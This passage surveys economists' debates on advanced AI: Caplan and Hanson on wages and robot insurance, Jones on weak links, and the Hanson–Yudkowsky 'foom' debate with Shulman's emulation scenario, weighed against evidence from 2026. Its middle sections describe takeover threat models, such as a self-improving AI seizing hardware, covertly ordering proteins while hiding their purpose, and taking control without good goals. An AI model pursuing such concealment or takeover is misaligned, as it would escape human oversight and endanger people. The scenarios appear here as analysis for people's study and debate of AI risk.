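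Several of Caplan's readers objected that many people own almost nothing. A machine's subsistence wage could cover just a little space, a few watts of power and a network connection, and no human could live on that. In a later Econlib post, Caplan conceded that people with no assets but their labour would be poor, but argued that even a token investment would make someone rich, and that modest charity could support everyone else. A commenter, Vladimir, cited Rowe and replied that rents would rise exorbitantly. That objection is serious for anyone whose investment does not include land. Another commenter thought taller buildings and settlements at sea might hold rents down.

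The journalist Matthew Yglesias read Caplan's forecast as a case for socialism, because people could share out what mere machines produced. Caplan answered that the machines' owners would resist, invest less and move their capital abroad.

Hanson later proposed, on Overcoming Bias, a way for workers to insure against robots taking most jobs. A fund buys assets likely to keep their value either way, such as global shares, bonds and property, and splits each asset into two claims. Workers buy the claim that pays out if robots take most jobs by a set date, and investors buy the claim that pays out if they do not. One possible trigger is a fall in the share of people in the labour force from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. If investors put the chance at 10%, a worker could buy the claim on $100 of shares for roughly $10, or for more if investors expected shares to soar in that event.

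The scheme doesn't depend on a forecast of when robots will arrive. Because the assets already exist, no insurer can go bankrupt by paying everyone at once. But people with no savings cannot buy in, and a worker whose pay collapsed while half the population still had jobs would get nothing.

### Weak links and the pace of change

Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but expects "weak links" to delay it. Producing anything takes many tasks, and failure at one can spoil the rest, as when a faulty seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run.

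This is a stronger form of complementarity than Hanson assumed. If output depends equally on two tasks and machines become a million times better at one of them, output rises a thousandfold in an equation of Hanson's kind. If the tasks are weak links, so that output is limited mainly by the worse one, it might only double. One such formula is 2/(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the amounts of each task done. If x and y start equal, improving x alone can never more than double output.

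American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. Further advances like these might not change that rate, and spending on computers shows why. Computers are everywhere, but their prices fall so fast that information technology has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of American output since the mid-1980s. In simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth eventually becomes explosive, but the transition is slow because large gains come only once machines do the great majority of the remaining tasks. That supports Hanson's prediction of explosive growth but undermines his view that the transition would take only a few years.

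The two economists have similar views on wages. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay for the rest, but that automating all of them, as self-driving cars may do to Uber drivers, lowers pay.

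## One machine taking over or a whole economy speeding up

Hanson expected many competing firms to build the machines that would speed up growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, a scenario called "foom". If Yudkowsky is right, Hanson's forecasts of wages and rents hardly matter, because the outcome depends on the goals of one machine. Neither of Roberts's two main doubts, as Hanson reported them, was about this possibility.

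Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated it in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, five months after the podcast, according to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 book of the same title collects the blog posts, including contributions from the researcher Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller.

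### How one AI could pull ahead

Yudkowsky began by observing that the processes that produce improvements have themselves stayed almost the same throughout history. Natural selection produced better animals but kept working the same way, apart from rare changes such as the arrival of sexual reproduction. People have since produced better tools and science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. An AI that could rewrite its own design would be different, because an improvement could also make it better at finding the next one.

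Yudkowsky compared this to two ways of holding a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. Someone who reinvests it earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. The equation changes from y = m × t to dy/dt = m × y, where y is the total, t is time and m is a constant. Yudkowsky did not think equations this simple could describe a real AI, but he used them to explain why he would not extend past growth rates, as Hanson did, into a future with a feedback loop that the past lacked.

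In Yudkowsky's scenario, programmers first build an AI that is worse at research than they are but much faster. If they left it alone too early, it would find a few improvements and then stop, as happened with Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb. So the programmers keep working on it until each change it makes allows more than one further change. It then quickly becomes as capable as a very smart human. At that point it can do AI research as well as its creators, and the fastest growth begins.

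Spare hardware would speed this up. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a successful AI spreading to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Computer chips performed two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. On these assumptions, an AI with a small lead could finish improving itself before its rivals had started. It would still need some power over the physical world. Yudkowsky suggested it could order proteins from laboratories by post and hide what they were for, but Hanson doubted a few proteins would be enough.

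Yudkowsky thought a slow, steady version of this process very unlikely. To see why, suppose that dy/dt = y^p, where y is the AI's ability. If p is less than 1, the growth rate keeps falling. If p is more than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time, as output does in Roodman's model. Only when p is exactly 1 does ability double at regular intervals. Self-improvement should therefore either fizzle out or explode. Yudkowsky argued that it need not fizzle out, since the evolution of human brains showed no sign that further gains were getting harder. But the world economy is a counterexample to the rest of the argument. Output pays for research, which raises output, yet its growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900.

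### Small innovations and leaks

Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a few brilliant ideas about self-improvement could put a small group far ahead of everyone else, they would have done so for Engelbart's team. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because a mouse does not change the brain of the person using it.

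A group with an important innovation loses its lead if others can copy it. Hanson thought humans gained so much over other animals mainly because chimpanzees could not borrow the genes behind human intelligence. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could learn from them. Britain dominated the world for a time after starting the Industrial Revolution, but other countries industrialised too. Hanson expected shared technical standards, common suppliers and leaks of information to limit future leads in the same way.

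Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to explain why improvements discovered by one AI would not soon spread to others. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. Two AIs might each have a concept of an apple, but it would be as if they had stored it in different languages. He also argued that an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would trade pieces of their minds. But rival developers can also copy a general design or a training method, and Yudkowsky accepted that major insights might be worth selling.

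The two men also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on theories that had already worked on familiar cases, because inventing a new theory about the distant future is too easy. Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have helped anyone predict the effects of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson admitted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well.

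Yudkowsky also objected to using one doubling time for every innovation. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years, but he thought a self-improving AI might make it double much more often than once a month. Hanson replied that he had never claimed all innovations would have the same effect. His estimate was for the next jump, whatever its cause, so it is a poor guide for anyone who already knows that the cause will be AI.

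In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson traced the argument for a sudden takeoff to the assumption that human intelligence relies on a small number of algorithms or large-scale features of the brain. If so, one new insight could improve AI greatly and make the next insight easier to find. Hanson doubted that even insect intelligence relies on so few algorithms or features. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that it lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

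At Econlib (2013), Caplan agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once. But he was surprised that Hanson considered superintelligence plausible at all.

### Emulations and a sudden lead

Shulman's objection is harder for Hanson to dismiss because it starts from Hanson's own premises. The project that creates the first useful emulation might employ thousands of human engineers. Once running an emulation costs less than an engineer's wage, the project can copy its best engineers and have the copies work on making emulations cheaper. From then on, the size of its research team depends on how many computers it can get rather than how many skilled people it can find and train.

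Shulman described the process with three quantities, which give the equation

ds/dt = h × e

Here s is the project's knowledge, measured in years of research, and h is its stock of hardware. Software efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady pace, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as fast. A project whose knowledge doubled once a year could double it every five weeks if a government gave it ten times as much hardware.

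Shulman expected governments to take over any such project once they learned of it. If they did not, the project could earn money by selling music, books and games over the internet without revealing that emulations had made them. No company or army has had a workforce as large and united as the project's would be. The workers would start out with the same aims, and the project could reload old copies of them if their loyalty slipped.

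Hanson replied that Shulman had confused having money with being good at research. A project that profits from emulations can invest in better ones, but so can anyone else with money. Using its own emulations also costs the project the rent that other firms would pay for them. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Hanson also doubted that copies would stay united, since even twins fight, and complained that Shulman assumed everyone would behave as if they were at war. He could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead.

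Hanson was right that the emulations have a cost, but that does not fully answer Shulman. If the leader refuses to rent any out, its rivals cannot get them at any price and must keep hiring humans. A year's lead also matters more when the emulated researchers are fast. At a thousand times human speed, they could do a thousand years of thinking in that year, although physical experiments would not speed up as much.

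Shulman's scenario is more likely if cell models arrive last, after computers have become cheap. If computing power arrives last, the first emulations may be slow as well as expensive. Miller imagined an emulation that took ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, which would give rivals time to catch up.

### Whether such a future would be good

Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its final goals were good for people. A single mind more powerful than all others could qualify if it did not kill people or order them around. His nightmare was that programmers who understood little of what they had built would push an AI past the threshold, and it would end up in control without such goals. Hanson put more trust in trade, law and self-interest. He wrote a post titled "Prefer Law to Values", which the writer Richard Hanania lists in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*.

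On the podcast, Hanson defended the virtues of the world he forecast, even though most emulations there would earn only a subsistence wage. Shulman thought competition would also make their lives precarious. Since owners can copy the best worker in any trade, copies of an emulation only slightly more productive than its rivals could outbid them all for hardware. The losers would face "eviction", meaning computers would stop running them. When an accounting rule changed, for example, training one copy and duplicating it would cost less than retraining them all, so the trained copies would displace the untrained ones.

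Yudkowsky was also troubled by how engineers would make emulations cheaper. Hanson expected them to cut corners and check whether the emulation stayed sane. Yudkowsky thought an economist should at least mention that this could involve torture and murder. Hanson answered that experiments on a willing volunteer were not obviously unethical, and that he had been making a forecast, not a moral argument.

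Humans who lived on their investments would need the emulations to respect their property. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that minds smarter, faster and far more numerous than their owners would tolerate this for more than a week. Hanson asked why anyone should assume that a poor majority would kill a rich minority. Shulman replied that most genocides of the past hundred years had involved murdering unusually prosperous minorities. That suggests which groups are in danger when mass killing happens, but it does not show that inequality usually leads to it. Shulman's other point is harder to answer. Even if emulations only shared out wealth equally, as modern societies partly do through taxes, each human's share would be too small to live on. Caplan's prediction that humans would live well while robots earned a subsistence wage therefore depends on politics as much as economics.

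Caplan criticized *The Age of Em*, Hanson's fuller account of this world, at Econlib (2016). He was willing to assume that brain emulation would work, but complained that the reasoning from there "simply isn't very rigorous".

Hanson has more recently described AIs as humanity's descendants. The podcast The Trajectory interviewed him for a series about which posthuman minds deserve to steer the future. Someone who sees AIs as descendants may accept that they will one day run things, as parents accept that their children will. Yudkowsky worries that these descendants might care about nothing that humans value. In April 2023, the hosts of the podcast Bankless summed up Hanson's position by saying that AI would not kill everyone but people might become its pets.

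### Roberts returns to the subject

Roberts discussed the danger of AI in several interviews in 2023, including one with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. On 8 May he spoke to Yudkowsky, who by then was certain that everyone would die once AI became smarter than people, according to the description of EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023). The same month he interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain risk, according to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). On 27 June he interviewed Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI (EconTalk, 2023). Roberts clearly thought the subject deserved his listeners' attention, but his choice of guests doesn't show which side he agreed with.

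Hanson still disagreed with Yudkowsky. In his interview with Hanania that year, he put the probability that a fast AI takeoff would end the world at less than 1%.

### The evidence in 2026

AI has not developed quite as either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could automate one demanding job, such as biological research, without building a system that could learn many others. The general-purpose models of 2026 support this claim. But he also expected that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. Models now surpass experts at many kinds of mental work, and their developers are still improving them from one version to the next. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, because the models' abilities are uneven and he expected the explosion only when an AI understood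 how to do AI research. He has since written that AI became general earlier and faster than he had argued it would in his debate with Hanson.

No company is far ahead, judging by released models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. This fits well with Hanson's theory that innovations leak, but it is weak evidence against foom, since the leading companies have stronger unreleased models and one company could still pull ahead suddenly.

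AI has also begun to contribute to its own development. Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* that agents were emerging that could run experiments, debug models and optimise chips with little supervision, but that real bottlenecks remained.

Such agents are an early form of the feedback loop that Yudkowsky described, so they are slight evidence for his view. But Hanson also expected machine workers to improve machines. The two disagreed about whether one project could keep the benefits to itself, and these agents do not settle that.

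Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could suddenly acquire thousands of times more hardware looks less plausible now that the leading models already need huge data centres. In 2008 he considered the case of an AI that already needed huge amounts of hardware, and accepted that it could not take off merely by adding computers and would first have to find much better methods.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall predicted a more ordinary kind of acceleration in a 2016 comment on the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's blog. He wrote that AI would start to work long before any AI took off by improving itself, and that people would notice and money and talent would follow. Hall thought Hanson was probably right to reject foom but wrong to expect brain emulation before AI.
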